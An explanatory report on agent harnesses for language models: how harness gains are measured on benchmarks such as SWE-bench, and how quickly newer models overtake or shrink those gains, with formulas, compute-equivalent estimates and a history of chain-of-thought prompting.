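# How quickly model updates absorb the gains from agent harnesses

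## What an agent harness is and how its gain is measured

An agent harness is the software around an AI language model that lets the model carry out tasks. On its own, a model only takes in and produces text. It cannot open files, run programs, or retain anything from one call to the next. The harness makes up for these limits. It sends the model instructions, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, and stops when the model finishes or the budget runs out. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses that programmers use for everyday work. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

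The same model can score much higher in one harness than in another, so developers put a lot of work into harnesses. But models improve too, and a new model in a very plain harness sometimes matches what its predecessor achieved only in an elaborate one. How often and how quickly this happens matters to anyone deciding whether a harness is worth building. It also matters to people who test models for dangerous abilities, because a test in one harness may understate what the same model could do in a better one.

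The term "harness" is new, and people use it loosely. In *Harness Engineering*, an engineer's memo from mid-February, Böckeler (2026) called the term two weeks old and half expected somebody to apply it soon to a code reviewer made of a single prompt. Many researchers say "scaffold" for the same thing. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) usefully exclude from the harness the model's weights and training data, as well as the environment the agent works on, such as the code under repair. An "evaluation harness" is a different thing, a program that runs a finished agent through a set of test tasks.

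### The loop

All eleven systems in the source-code study run some variation of a loop called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Yao, Zhao and colleagues proposed it in *ReAct* (2022), when researchers mostly studied the two abilities separately. A ReAct agent writes a thought, takes an action, reads the resulting observation, then repeats. The agent's set of possible actions *A* grows to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought is an action in *L* that changes nothing outside the text, but the model reads it before the next step, so it affects what the model does. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points on a text game of household chores and by 10 on a simulated web shop. But on one set of trivia-style questions it scored 27.4%, against 29.4% for reasoning without lookups, and the model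 often got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

For example, suppose a user reports that a program crashes when it computes the average of an empty list. The harness combines its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's report into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command. In this case, the command searches the project for the word "average". The harness runs the search and appends the result to the prompt. On the second call, the model requests the contents of the file the search found. On the third it writes an edit that returns zero for an empty list, and on the fourth it requests a run of the project's tests. One test fails because other parts of the program are written to handle "no value" there, not zero. The harness appends the error message, the fifth call corrects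 the edit, and the sixth reruns the tests, which pass. The seventh output is a message telling the user that the bug is fixed, with no tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same ending for OpenAI's harness, in which the loop repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call, and control then returns to the user.

Without the loop, the model would have had one attempt and answered "zero". It saw the failing test only after the harness ran it.

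The harness also re-sent the whole growing transcript at every call. Bolin concedes that the total text sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length, though OpenAI reuses earlier computation to reduce the work. The transcript also has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill that window.

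### The parts, and how few of them a harness needs

Most of what harnesses add to the bare loop belongs to one of six components. The system prompt holds the standing instructions, among which *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) lists an identity for the agent, usage notes for each tool and rules of behaviour. Tools are actions the model can request, such as reading a file, running a shell command or searching the web. Context handling keeps the transcript within the context window, either by compaction, which replaces a long history with a short summary, or by a reset, which starts a new conversation from saved notes. Planning usually means a to-do list that the harness stores and repeatedly adds to the prompt. A subagent is a separate model run that takes on part of the task. It has its own context window, instructions and tools, and returns only a summary of its answer to the main agent (*RocketSmith*,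 2026). An evaluator checks the work, through tests or another model call that judges the result. For example, the open-source harness Hermes blocks a final answer if the agent has changed code without producing new evidence that the code works.

Permissions determine which actions run automatically, which need a person's approval and which the harness blocks. Gertler and colleagues distinguish them from the sandbox, the technical barrier that limits file and network access, because either can fail while the other works. For example, a program can delete the user's work inside a sandbox that is working correctly.

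A harness can leave out nearly all of this. mini-SWE-agent, which researchers at Princeton and Stanford wrote as a baseline, has a core of about 100 lines of Python: a loop, a prompt template, limits on steps and cost, and one tool, the bash command line. It has no planning, subagents or compaction, and its message history grows until the context window is full. Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 tools in Claude Code and 17 in OpenCode, a popular open-source harness. They also counted about 1.1 million lines of code in Codex.

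Those sizes are a poor guide to scores. Most of the code in the big products serves safety, recovery, plugins and user interfaces, and roughly three-fifths of OpenCode's source, excluding tests, is its terminal, web and desktop apps. Barbaste and colleagues also note that mini-SWE-agent reports results in the same range as far larger systems. They acknowledge that the figures are self-reported and come from different models and dates, so the comparison cannot settle how much a harness adds. Measuring that requires running the same model on the same tasks in both harnesses.

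### SWE-bench

The tasks most often come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, went through about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with tests. The model gets the issue's text and the code from before the repair, and must write a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. Every task has at least one test that failed before the human repair and passed after it, and a typical task has about 50 more that check whether anything else broke. Grading is automatic, and a patch counts only if it applies cleanly and passes all these tests. The best model of the time, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It worked without a loop, writing one patch after a text search had picked some files.

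Several versions of SWE-bench are in use. Lite has 300 of the more self-contained tasks. Verified has 500 tasks that human annotators checked for clarity and solvability. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, as harder, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages.

SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard provides a useful baseline for measuring harnesses. It runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score come from the models. According to SWE-bench, however, results from versions 1.x and 2.x of the agent are not necessarily comparable, because the older version extracted commands from the model's prose and the newer one uses structured tool calls. A baseline score is therefore ambiguous without a version number.

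Verified also suffers from contamination, the leaking of test material into training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as a reason for abandoning the benchmark. A model that has memorised a repair needs little help from a harness to reproduce it, so contamination can make it look as if the model has improved enough to need the harness less.

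### Harness gain, overtaking and shrinkage

Write S(m, h) for the score of model m in harness h, and h₀ for the baseline harness, usually a minimal one. The harness gain is what the better harness adds for a given model:

G(m) = S(m, h) − S(m, h₀)

Now let m′ be a newer model. The share of the old gain that m′ recovers while still in the baseline harness is

R = (S(m′, h₀) − S(m, h₀)) / G(m)

When R reaches 1, the new model has overtaken the old one: it gets, in the baseline, the score for which the old model needed the better harness. Shrinkage compares what the harness adds to each model:

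shrinkage = 1 − G(m′) / G(m)

People who say that a new model has "absorbed" a harness may mean overtaking, where the new model in the baseline outscores the old model in the better harness, or shrinkage, where the better harness adds less to the new model than it did to the old one. A new model can overtake the old harness score with little shrinkage. For example, an old model might score 40 in the baseline and 55 in the better harness, and a new model 57 and 70. The new model's baseline score is 17 points higher than the old model's, and the harness added 15 points to the old model, so R is 17/15, or 1.13. The harness adds 13 points to the new model, so shrinkage is 1 − 13/15, or 13%.

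The formula for R doesn't include the new model's score in the better harness, so the common announcement that a new model beats the old model combined with its harness cannot show that the harness is obsolete. The table holds the old model's scores at 40 and 55 and varies the new model's.

| New model, baseline | New model, better harness | Share recovered | Gain | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
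| 57 | 70 | 113% | 13 | 13% |
| 57 | 58 | 113% | 1 | 93% |
| 57 | 75 | 113% | 18 | −20% |
| 46 | 48 | 40% | 2 | 87% |

Overtaking is identical in the top three rows, but the sensible decision differs. With scores of 57 and 58, a developer should probably drop the harness and save the upkeep. With 57 and 70, dropping it means losing 13 tasks in every hundred. In the bottom row, the new model has overtaken nothing, yet the harness barely helps it, as might happen if the harness's instructions were written around the old model's habits. Anyone deciding whether to keep a harness needs to compare G(m′) with what the harness costs to run. The recovered share is more useful for forecasting how long it will be until a model with a plain setup can do what today takes an elaborate one.

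A new model that overtakes an old model with its harness may not solve the same tasks. In one of the original SWE-bench settings, Claude 2 resolved 110 tasks and a smaller fine-tuned model resolved 91, but Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that the smaller model had solved. A new model that scores 57 may therefore still fail many tasks that the old model solved with its harness.

Measuring shrinkage requires four scores, each with its own sampling error. On a 500-task benchmark, the difference between a 15-point and a 13-point gain has a standard error of about 4.3 points if the four runs are independent. Comparing the runs task by task reduces that error, but a two-point change in gain from a single set of runs is still almost no evidence of a real change.

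### Ceilings, broken baselines and unequal budgets

Because scores stop at 100%, a harness can add at most 10 points to a model that scores 90% in the baseline. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, notes that recent models score so close together near the top of two well-known question-and-answer tests that small differences are hard to interpret. Coding scores are also rising toward the limit. OpenAI reports that frontier models' pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

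A standard correction is the logit transform, which replaces a score p, written as a fraction, with the logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The old model's step from 40 to 55 is a gain of 0.61 logits, and a later model's step from 90 to 95 is a gain of 0.75. The gain has shrunk by two-thirds in points but grown by about a quarter in logits. It grew in logits because the harness removed half of the later model's failures (10 down to 5) but only a quarter of the old model's (60 down to 45). For the toy pair above, the logit gain falls from 0.61 to 0.57, a drop of 7%, compared with 13% in points.

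The logit transform is undefined at 0 and 100%, and it magnifies noise near those ends. With 500 tasks, the standard error of a single score is about 0.09 logits at 55% and 0.21 at 95%. The transform also treats 100% as reachable. If one task in twenty has a faulty test that no correct patch can pass, a model at 95% is already at the ceiling. The logit scale also doesn't suit every purpose, since a company that pays for solved tasks cares about percentage points. When the two scales give different results for shrinkage, it is best to report both.

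A baseline can also be so bad that almost anything improves on it. Gertler and colleagues cite GPT-4's rise on SWE-bench Lite from 2.7% in an early harness to 28.3% in an optimised one, CodeR, a gain of over 25 points. In the original results for GPT-4-turbo, which match the lower figure, only 29.67% of the model's patches applied to the code. The rest failed before any test could run. If those patches had applied and then succeeded at the same rate as the others, the baseline would have scored about 9%. This estimate is likely to be high, since badly formed patches probably cluster on hard tasks, but it suggests that several points of the gain came from fixing file formatting. The model also couldn't run code or look at other files in the baseline, so much of the remaining gain comes from having a loop at all. A later model that merely writes valid patches would seem to recover a good part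 of such a gain while learning nothing that a sophisticated harness does. This is the reason to use a working minimal agent as h₀.

Differences in spending and in the use of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, also confound the comparison. Gertler and colleagues describe one model that received the same prompt in two setups. As a single agent, it took 20 minutes and $9 to make a broken game. In a fuller harness with several agents, it took 6 hours and $200 to make a working one. Nobody can tell from these two runs how much of the improvement came from the harness design and how much came from spending 22 times as much.

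Which harness uses more tokens can change between model generations. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran successive DeepSeek models on a sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks in both OpenCode and the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek-V3 used about 104,000 prompt tokens per task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.16 million in OpenCode, eleven times as many. The much newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 1.86 million in mini-SWE-agent and 1.18 million in OpenCode, and its scores in the two harnesses were almost the same. OpenCode's advantage may have disappeared partly because the newer model used more tokens in mini-SWE-agent.

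Plotting score against spending for both harnesses shows the gain at equal cost. This can overcorrect for differences in spending, because some harnesses are partly meant to keep a model working. Hu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 a limit of 250 steps in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and its runs ended after an average of 16 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 36 in OpenCode.

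## Why a new model can make a harness unnecessary, and how long that should take

A harness gain can disappear because the new model learned in training to do what the harness did, or because the new model is better at everything. Other gains persist or even grow. A simple formula gives a first guess at how long a gain takes to disappear, roughly four to sixteen months for typical 2023 techniques, but the guess depends on a growth rate that nobody has measured well.

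### How models absorb a harness

Most directly, training can remove a weakness that part of a harness compensated for. Prompt writers used to tell models to think through a problem step by step because this improved the answers. Developers have since turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The resulting models, including OpenAI's o3, reason at length without being told to, so the instruction is redundant. o3 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o predicted text about equally well after their first stage of training, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives GPT-4o a capability score of 127 and o3 a score of 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

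A new model could make a lot of harness code unnecessary. *SIA*, a paper on self-improving agents, observes that when models rewrite harnesses around frozen weights, the edits mostly concern parsing output, retrying failed calls and dispatching tools, and rarely add reasoning about the subject matter. Once a model reliably writes valid tool calls, the code that repairs invalid ones goes unused. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) describes the engineer's problem as working out which parts of a harness are essential and which only suit models of a certain ability.

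Developers can also train a model inside a harness, or on transcripts from one. They run the agent on many tasks, keep the transcripts that end in passing tests, and fine-tune the model on those. The new model may then solve on the first try problems that its predecessor solved only after a few error messages. TechTalks' *How self-improving harnesses are rewriting the agent engineering playbook* (2026) describes an open-source system that rewrites the harness and trains the model together. Rewriting the harness alone brought an average gain of 14.5% across three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and training the model as well brought another 4.7%.

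Training of this kind may not shrink the harness gain, though. The model learns to exploit one particular harness, so its score there can rise more than its score in a plain loop, which would make G(m′) larger than G(m).

General progress can make a harness unnecessary even when unrelated to it. A larger model with better training data makes fewer mistakes of most kinds, and at some point it outperforms the old model with its harness, whether or not the harness adds less to the new model than it did to the old one.

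In a July 2026 post on X, the AI researcher Lilian Weng expected smarter models to keep harnesses simple and absorb many of the gains harnesses provide. Weng also expected people to still have to specify goals and context, which training cannot supply in advance.

### Gains that can last

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so they cannot contain this morning's news, the current state of a user's files, or permission to send an email. Training can teach a model to call a search engine, but something outside the model still has to provide the search engine.

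In *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model in a baseline harness beat a weaker model with a better harness on general agent tasks, but fell far short of it on search tasks. The baseline harness has only a command line and a way to submit an answer. On search tasks in this harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 11.7 and the stronger GLM-5.2 scored 18.0. With a better harness written by GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 45.4. If GLM-5.2 stands in for a newer model, the model upgrade recovered only 19% of the gain from the better harness. On general agent tasks, such as handling email, GLM-5.2 scored 73.4 in the baseline harness, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored at most 59.4 in any harness that the study's models wrote for it.

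A model's weights also don't contain the results of tests on code it has just written, so a harness that runs those tests will probably still help a new model, but by less. Test results add nothing useful when the first patch is already correct, so their benefit shrinks as the model gets more patches right on the first try.

A harness gain can also grow when a stronger model can use parts of the harness that a weaker one handled badly. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) cites a method that lets a model design its own improvement process as it runs. The method beat more rigid pipelines with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one. Step-by-step prompting, in its early days, also typically helped larger models more, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues,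 2023). The paper adds that many techniques start working only once a model is large enough.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare techniques that researchers had tested on different benchmarks. Because ten extra points on a maths test are not equivalent to ten on a trivia quiz, they converted each improvement into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique.

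In principle, we can measure the gain from a technique as the ratio C′/C. C is the compute used to train a model as efficiently as possible, and C′ is the compute at which a model without the technique would reach the score that the first model gets with it.

In practice nobody trains a series of large models to find C′, and Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They looked for published cases in which a small model with the technique beat a bigger one without it. One example is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. Training Toolformer took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, while training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, some twenty times as many. The gain is given as "over 20" because GPT-3 scored lower even with that much more compute.

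This bound is looser than it looks because GPT-3 was trained on less text than later scaling research recommends for a model of its size. A better-trained model might have matched Toolformer with less compute. Davidson and colleagues say they have little confidence in any single estimate but more in the overall picture.

They sorted the techniques into five kinds. The table gives an example of each, with its costs.

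| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | thinking step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches over solutions | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 times |
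| Solution choice | a second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | fine-tuning on the model's own puzzles and checked solutions | over 22 on a coding benchmark | about 0.04% | unchanged |

Epoch AI, a research institute that collaborated on the study, published a summary under the same title. It gives the typical gain as 5 to 20 times in the subtitle and 5 to 30 times in the results. Some gains were far larger. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text and then taking a majority vote over many answers was equivalent to using over 2,000 times the compute on two maths benchmarks, but only over 6 times on two broader science benchmarks.

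Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer because such techniques are cheap and many people can add them after a model's release. Protective measures would start before a model reaches the capability level known to be dangerous.

These figures are a weak guide to harnesses such as Claude Code. The data techniques change the model's weights, so they aren't parts of a harness. Only one entry in the survey is an agent with a compute estimate, and that estimate comes from short programming exercises, at 80 times the running cost. A current coding harness used for long repairs could be worth much more than 20 times the compute, or much less than 5 times.

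### The overtaking time

A compute-equivalent gain is easy to convert into a length of time. Suppose a harness improves results as much as multiplying training compute by k would, and developers' effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for efficiency, so a new method that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles effective compute.

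The old model has effective compute E. In its better harness it scores what a bare model with kE would score. After t years, new models have effective compute E·gᵗ. A new model in the baseline harness draws level when

E·gᵗ = kE, so t = ln k / ln g

With g = 10, a harness worth 5 times the compute stays ahead for about 8 months, and one worth 20 times the compute stays ahead for about 16 months. Quadrupling k only doubles the time here because progress multiplies effective compute each year.

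| Growth in effective compute per year | Harness worth 5 times the compute | Harness worth 20 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 14 months | 26 months |
| 10 times | 8 months | 16 months |
| 30 times | 6 months | 11 months |
| 100 times | 4 months | 8 months |

The formula predicts when a new model alone will outperform the older model with its harness, but not whether the harness will help the new model less. It also assumes that models improve smoothly, when in practice they improve in steps, with each release. If a developer releases a model every six months, a harness with an 8-month lead won't be overtaken until the second release, at 12 months.

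A bigger assumption is that effective compute helps equally on every task. If a developer trains a model specifically on the weakness the harness covers, overtaking can come much sooner than the formula predicts. If the harness supplies live search results, extra compute may never replace them, in which case k is effectively infinite.

Coding seems to be a case of fast, targeted progress. The eight-month rise that OpenAI reported on SWE-bench Pro amounts to 2.6 logits. At that rate, model progress would match the 0.61-logit harness gain from the earlier example in less than two months. This comparison is rough because better harnesses may account for some of the improvement.

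### How fast effective compute grows

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that effective compute has two factors, training compute and the "compute multipliers" that researchers find by improving algorithms and architectures. Multiplying the yearly growth of the two factors gives g.

The multipliers are uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 conference paper, estimated how long better algorithms took to halve the compute needed for a given performance. Its interval ran from about 2 to 22 months, which means algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of between 1.5 and 64 per year. The paper attributed more of the overall progress to growth in compute than to better algorithms.

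In a newer experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) varied data and model design separately. They took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of them. Over the whole period, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. For g to reach 10, training compute would also have to grow about fivefold a year.

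Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3. Runs this small may not show the full benefit of recent methods. Davidson points out that many improvements help little or even hurt in small runs, and help more as compute grows (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026). So the multiplier at a leading lab could be well above 1.9.

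More direct evidence from a leading lab appeared in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's pretraining loss. This loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. The text in this case was OpenAI's own code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted a line with one bend to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

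It is tempting to put the factor of seven straight into the formula for overtaking time, but a fall in loss is not a growth rate of compute. The usual scaling law for loss is

L = L₀ + A·E^(−α)

where L₀ is the loss that no model can get below, and A and α are constants. If E grows g times a year, the loss falls at the rate α(L − L₀) ln g. With everything else equal, a fall 7.1 times as steep means that ln g is 7.1 times as large, so g turns into g to the power 7.1. An earlier g of 10 would have become more than 12 million a year, which is absurd. An earlier g of 1.3 would have become about 6.4, which is quite believable. So the likelier reading is that OpenAI's pretraining had almost stood still before 2026.

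Other observers reached that view from different evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training stages. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed work then arrived all at once. If so, the steep part of the line shows OpenAI catching up and is a poor basis for forecasting. The measurements could also be misleading, because OpenAI's held-out text set is small and its models have not all split text into tokens the same way.

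Even a perfect loss curve would leave out much of what g should include. Kaplan stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. GPT-4o and o3, for example, have similar loss, but their capability scores are 22 points apart. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR's researchers have since noted that two broad capability indices show no break in trend matching the one in loss.

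However, those indices have been rising faster for some time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and that the acceleration began in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which brought both a one-off jump and a faster trend. Cotra reports that capabilities at Anthropic progressed about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months.

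If an index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the rate at which it rises squares g and halves the overtaking time. A g of 10 would become 100, and the overtaking times of 8 and 16 months would fall to 4 and 8. Four to sixteen months is therefore a reasonable range for harnesses equivalent to 5 to 20 times the compute. This range leaves out most of the uncertainty about k. A one-off jump, like the arrival of reasoning models, could cut any of these times to almost nothing.

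*METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long a person takes to do them, grows about tenfold a year. This rate is sometimes confused with g, but it describes growth in task length and would equal g only by coincidence.

### The ceiling with frozen weights

The discussion above assumes the harness stays fixed while models improve. An agent can instead keep the same weights and rewrite its own harness. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that such an agent can extend its abilities, but only up to a limit set by its weights.

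Their reasoning begins with an agent that revises a draft in rounds. Write V(z) for the quality of a draft z, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ηₜ for the guaranteed improvement in round t. If B is the best quality the agent can reach from where it stands, the improvements can never add up to more than the distance to B:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V(z₀)

They must therefore shrink towards zero. Continued improvement requires raising B by enlarging the set of changes the agent can make. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation and reuse it in later rounds. It can then check patches that it could not check before, although its weights have not changed.

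Two assumptions turn this into a result about harnesses. The first is that rewriting the harness can enlarge the set of reachable changes while the weights stay frozen. The second is that no harness the model could construct can raise quality above some value V*(W), which depends only on the weights W. The agent therefore levels off at or below V*(W), and exceeding that value requires new weights or a new architecture.

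The proof is short, and the proof-checking language Lean confirms the algebra, so any doubt is about the assumptions. Evo-Bench offers some support for the assumption that rewriting the harness extends an agent's reach, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average search score rose from 11.7 to 46.5 in its best new harness. But some of the increase might come from tasks the agent used to solve occasionally and now solves reliably. The ceiling is even harder to test, because nobody knows how to measure V*(W).

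Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe, but did not run, an experiment that would test their hypothesis. It would hold the model fixed, add capabilities to the harness one at a time, and record both the improvement per round and how many tasks the agent can solve at least once in many tries.

Their results cannot settle the matter. They gave mini-SWE-agent four rounds to fix each of 55 SWE-bench Lite issues. The benefit of each extra round shrank towards zero, but the remaining tasks were also fewer and harder, which could explain the drop. In 401 real development sessions with AI, the amount of changed code fell steadily from one commit to the next. It fell the same way in 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools, so the decline may have nothing to do with a fixed set of reachable changes.

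If a harness only picks the best answer, the result can be no better than the best agent's, however many agents it runs. A majority vote can do better when agents fail on different tasks. But in a pool of 30 agents from one model family, a majority failed on 23 of the 55 tasks.

If the old weights have a ceiling, V*(W), then once a new model's bare score exceeds it, the old model can't regain the lead with any harness it can write. Until then, the old model might retake the lead by improving its harness. Safety testers should worry about the period before the ceiling is reached, because current frameworks schedule new assessments around training and could miss a rewritten harness.

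The argument has a gap, however, because the ceiling covers only harnesses the model itself can build. A person or a stronger model could write a better one, perhaps containing a program that solves the task outright.

### Models that write harnesses

Stronger models already build harnesses for weaker ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models build harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, on four sets of questions about what people in a story believe or want. Each builder saw 5% of the questions with their answers, and could write any prompts and code, test them on those questions and revise them. The researchers then ran each finished harness on the full set of 3,900 questions. The best one raised average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91, and every combination of builder and working environment they tried improved accuracy.

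Most of the improvement came from moving work out of the model, not from having it reason longer or answer more times. The builders wrote ordinary code for steps that GPT-5.4-mini got wrong, sent each type of question to its own procedure and enforced the answer format. On one set of questions, the best builders found rules that could replace almost all of the model's judgement. A score that comes mostly from code is weak evidence of what a frozen model can be made to do, although that score may be all a customer needs.

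In a broader test, Huang and colleagues gave nine models up to 48 hours and 20 attempts each to improve the bare harness around DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using 160 practice tasks. They then froze the resulting harnesses and ran them on 448 other tasks. The bare harness scored 29.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score to 46.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 45.8, while the weakest of the nine models added 6.2 points. A combination of three specialised, human-built harnesses scored 47.5.

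Search accounts for most of this gain. Judging by the published scores, the overall figure appears to weight search, office work and general tasks 2:2:1, so search contributed about 13 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6 points. The bare harness had no search tool, and the models wrote one. On office work, the best new harness added only 3.3 points and reached 41.7, below the human-built harness's 43.9. On general tasks, two models reached 59.4, compared with 56.3 for the human-built harness.

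The benchmark's design also favours large gains. Huang and colleagues chose tasks whose results tracked the quality of twelve trial harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 wrote some of these harnesses and were later tested on the benchmark. The researchers also ran each model only once.

In a follow-up, they repeated the process with other models doing the tasks. The table shows the overall scores when GLM-5.2 wrote the harness.

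| Model doing the tasks | Bare harness | New harness | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7 | 43.5 | 13.8 | 0.60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 48.4 | 10.4 | 0.43 |

Stronger models gained less, and the decline is steeper in logits than in points, so the 100% limit on scores does not explain it. Qian and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5.4-mini gained more than the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash. Both results look as though harness gains shrink as models improve, but they compare models from different developers at about the same time, and in Evo-Bench each model had a harness written for it. Measuring the shrinkage properly would require keeping one harness and changing only the model.

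A harness can even lower a stronger model's score on some tasks. When Qwen3.7-Max wrote the harness for GLM-5.2, the overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9, equivalent to 17 of 64 tasks. *Harness Self-Evolution*, summarising a separate 2026 study, describes writing good harness updates and benefiting from them as distinct abilities that do not reliably go together.

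Still, harness work has become cheap. A complete run on Evo-Bench cost under $40 with either GLM-5.2 or Qwen3.7-Max, and DeepSeek V4 Pro added 9.4 points for less than a dollar. Researchers are also building many more tests of harness improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, lists at least eleven benchmarks in which the task is to improve a harness.

Faster harness work changes the overtaking time. Suppose that people keep the old model in service and that improvements to its harness multiply k by h every year. The new model in the baseline harness now has a moving target, and it draws level after

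t = ln k / (ln g − ln h)

With k = 5 and g = 10, a harness that triples in value every year (h = 3) stays ahead for 16 months instead of 8. If h were as large as g, the new model would never catch up.

Evo-Bench gives some reason to doubt that h stays high for long. Most of the nine models found a good design early, and their later changes often made it worse. The two models that Huang and colleagues tested with twice the time and attempts did keep improving. But the harnesses remained primitive in places, and even GPT-5.6 Sol's had a verifier that accepted everything.

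## Early experiments with prompts and simple agents

Good measurements exist for two early cases. The first is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before it answers. Researchers have tested it on new models for almost five years, so their results show how the gain changed as models improved. The second is a March 2024 experiment in which METR compared how much training and harness work each added to GPT-4. It shows which added more at the time, but not how long either gain lasted.

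Developers have since replaced the models used in the 2022 to 2024 experiments, so the size of a gain on GPT-3 or GPT-4 is a poor guide to how much a harness adds now.

### Chain-of-thought prompting in 2022

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) compared two kinds of prompt that began with eight solved problems, one giving only the answers and the other also giving the steps. Adding the steps raised the score of Google's PaLM on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored lower with the steps.

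The researchers also used another Google model, LaMDA, to check where the gain came from. Worked steps raised its score from 6.5% to 14.3%. When LaMDA wrote a row of dots before its answer, it scored 6.4%, so extra computation alone didn't help. When it wrote the steps after the answer, it scored 6.1%, so the steps helped only when the model could use them to produce the answer.

Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and just added "Let's think step by step". That one sentence raised the same GPT-3 model's score from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier arithmetic set. Few harness components have added as much, though the added sentence did not help with common-sense questions.

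### The Wharton report of 2025

By June 2025 the same sentence helped much less. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton business school, tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It asked each question 25 times under each of three conditions. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any thinking, another told it to think step by step, and the third contained only the question.

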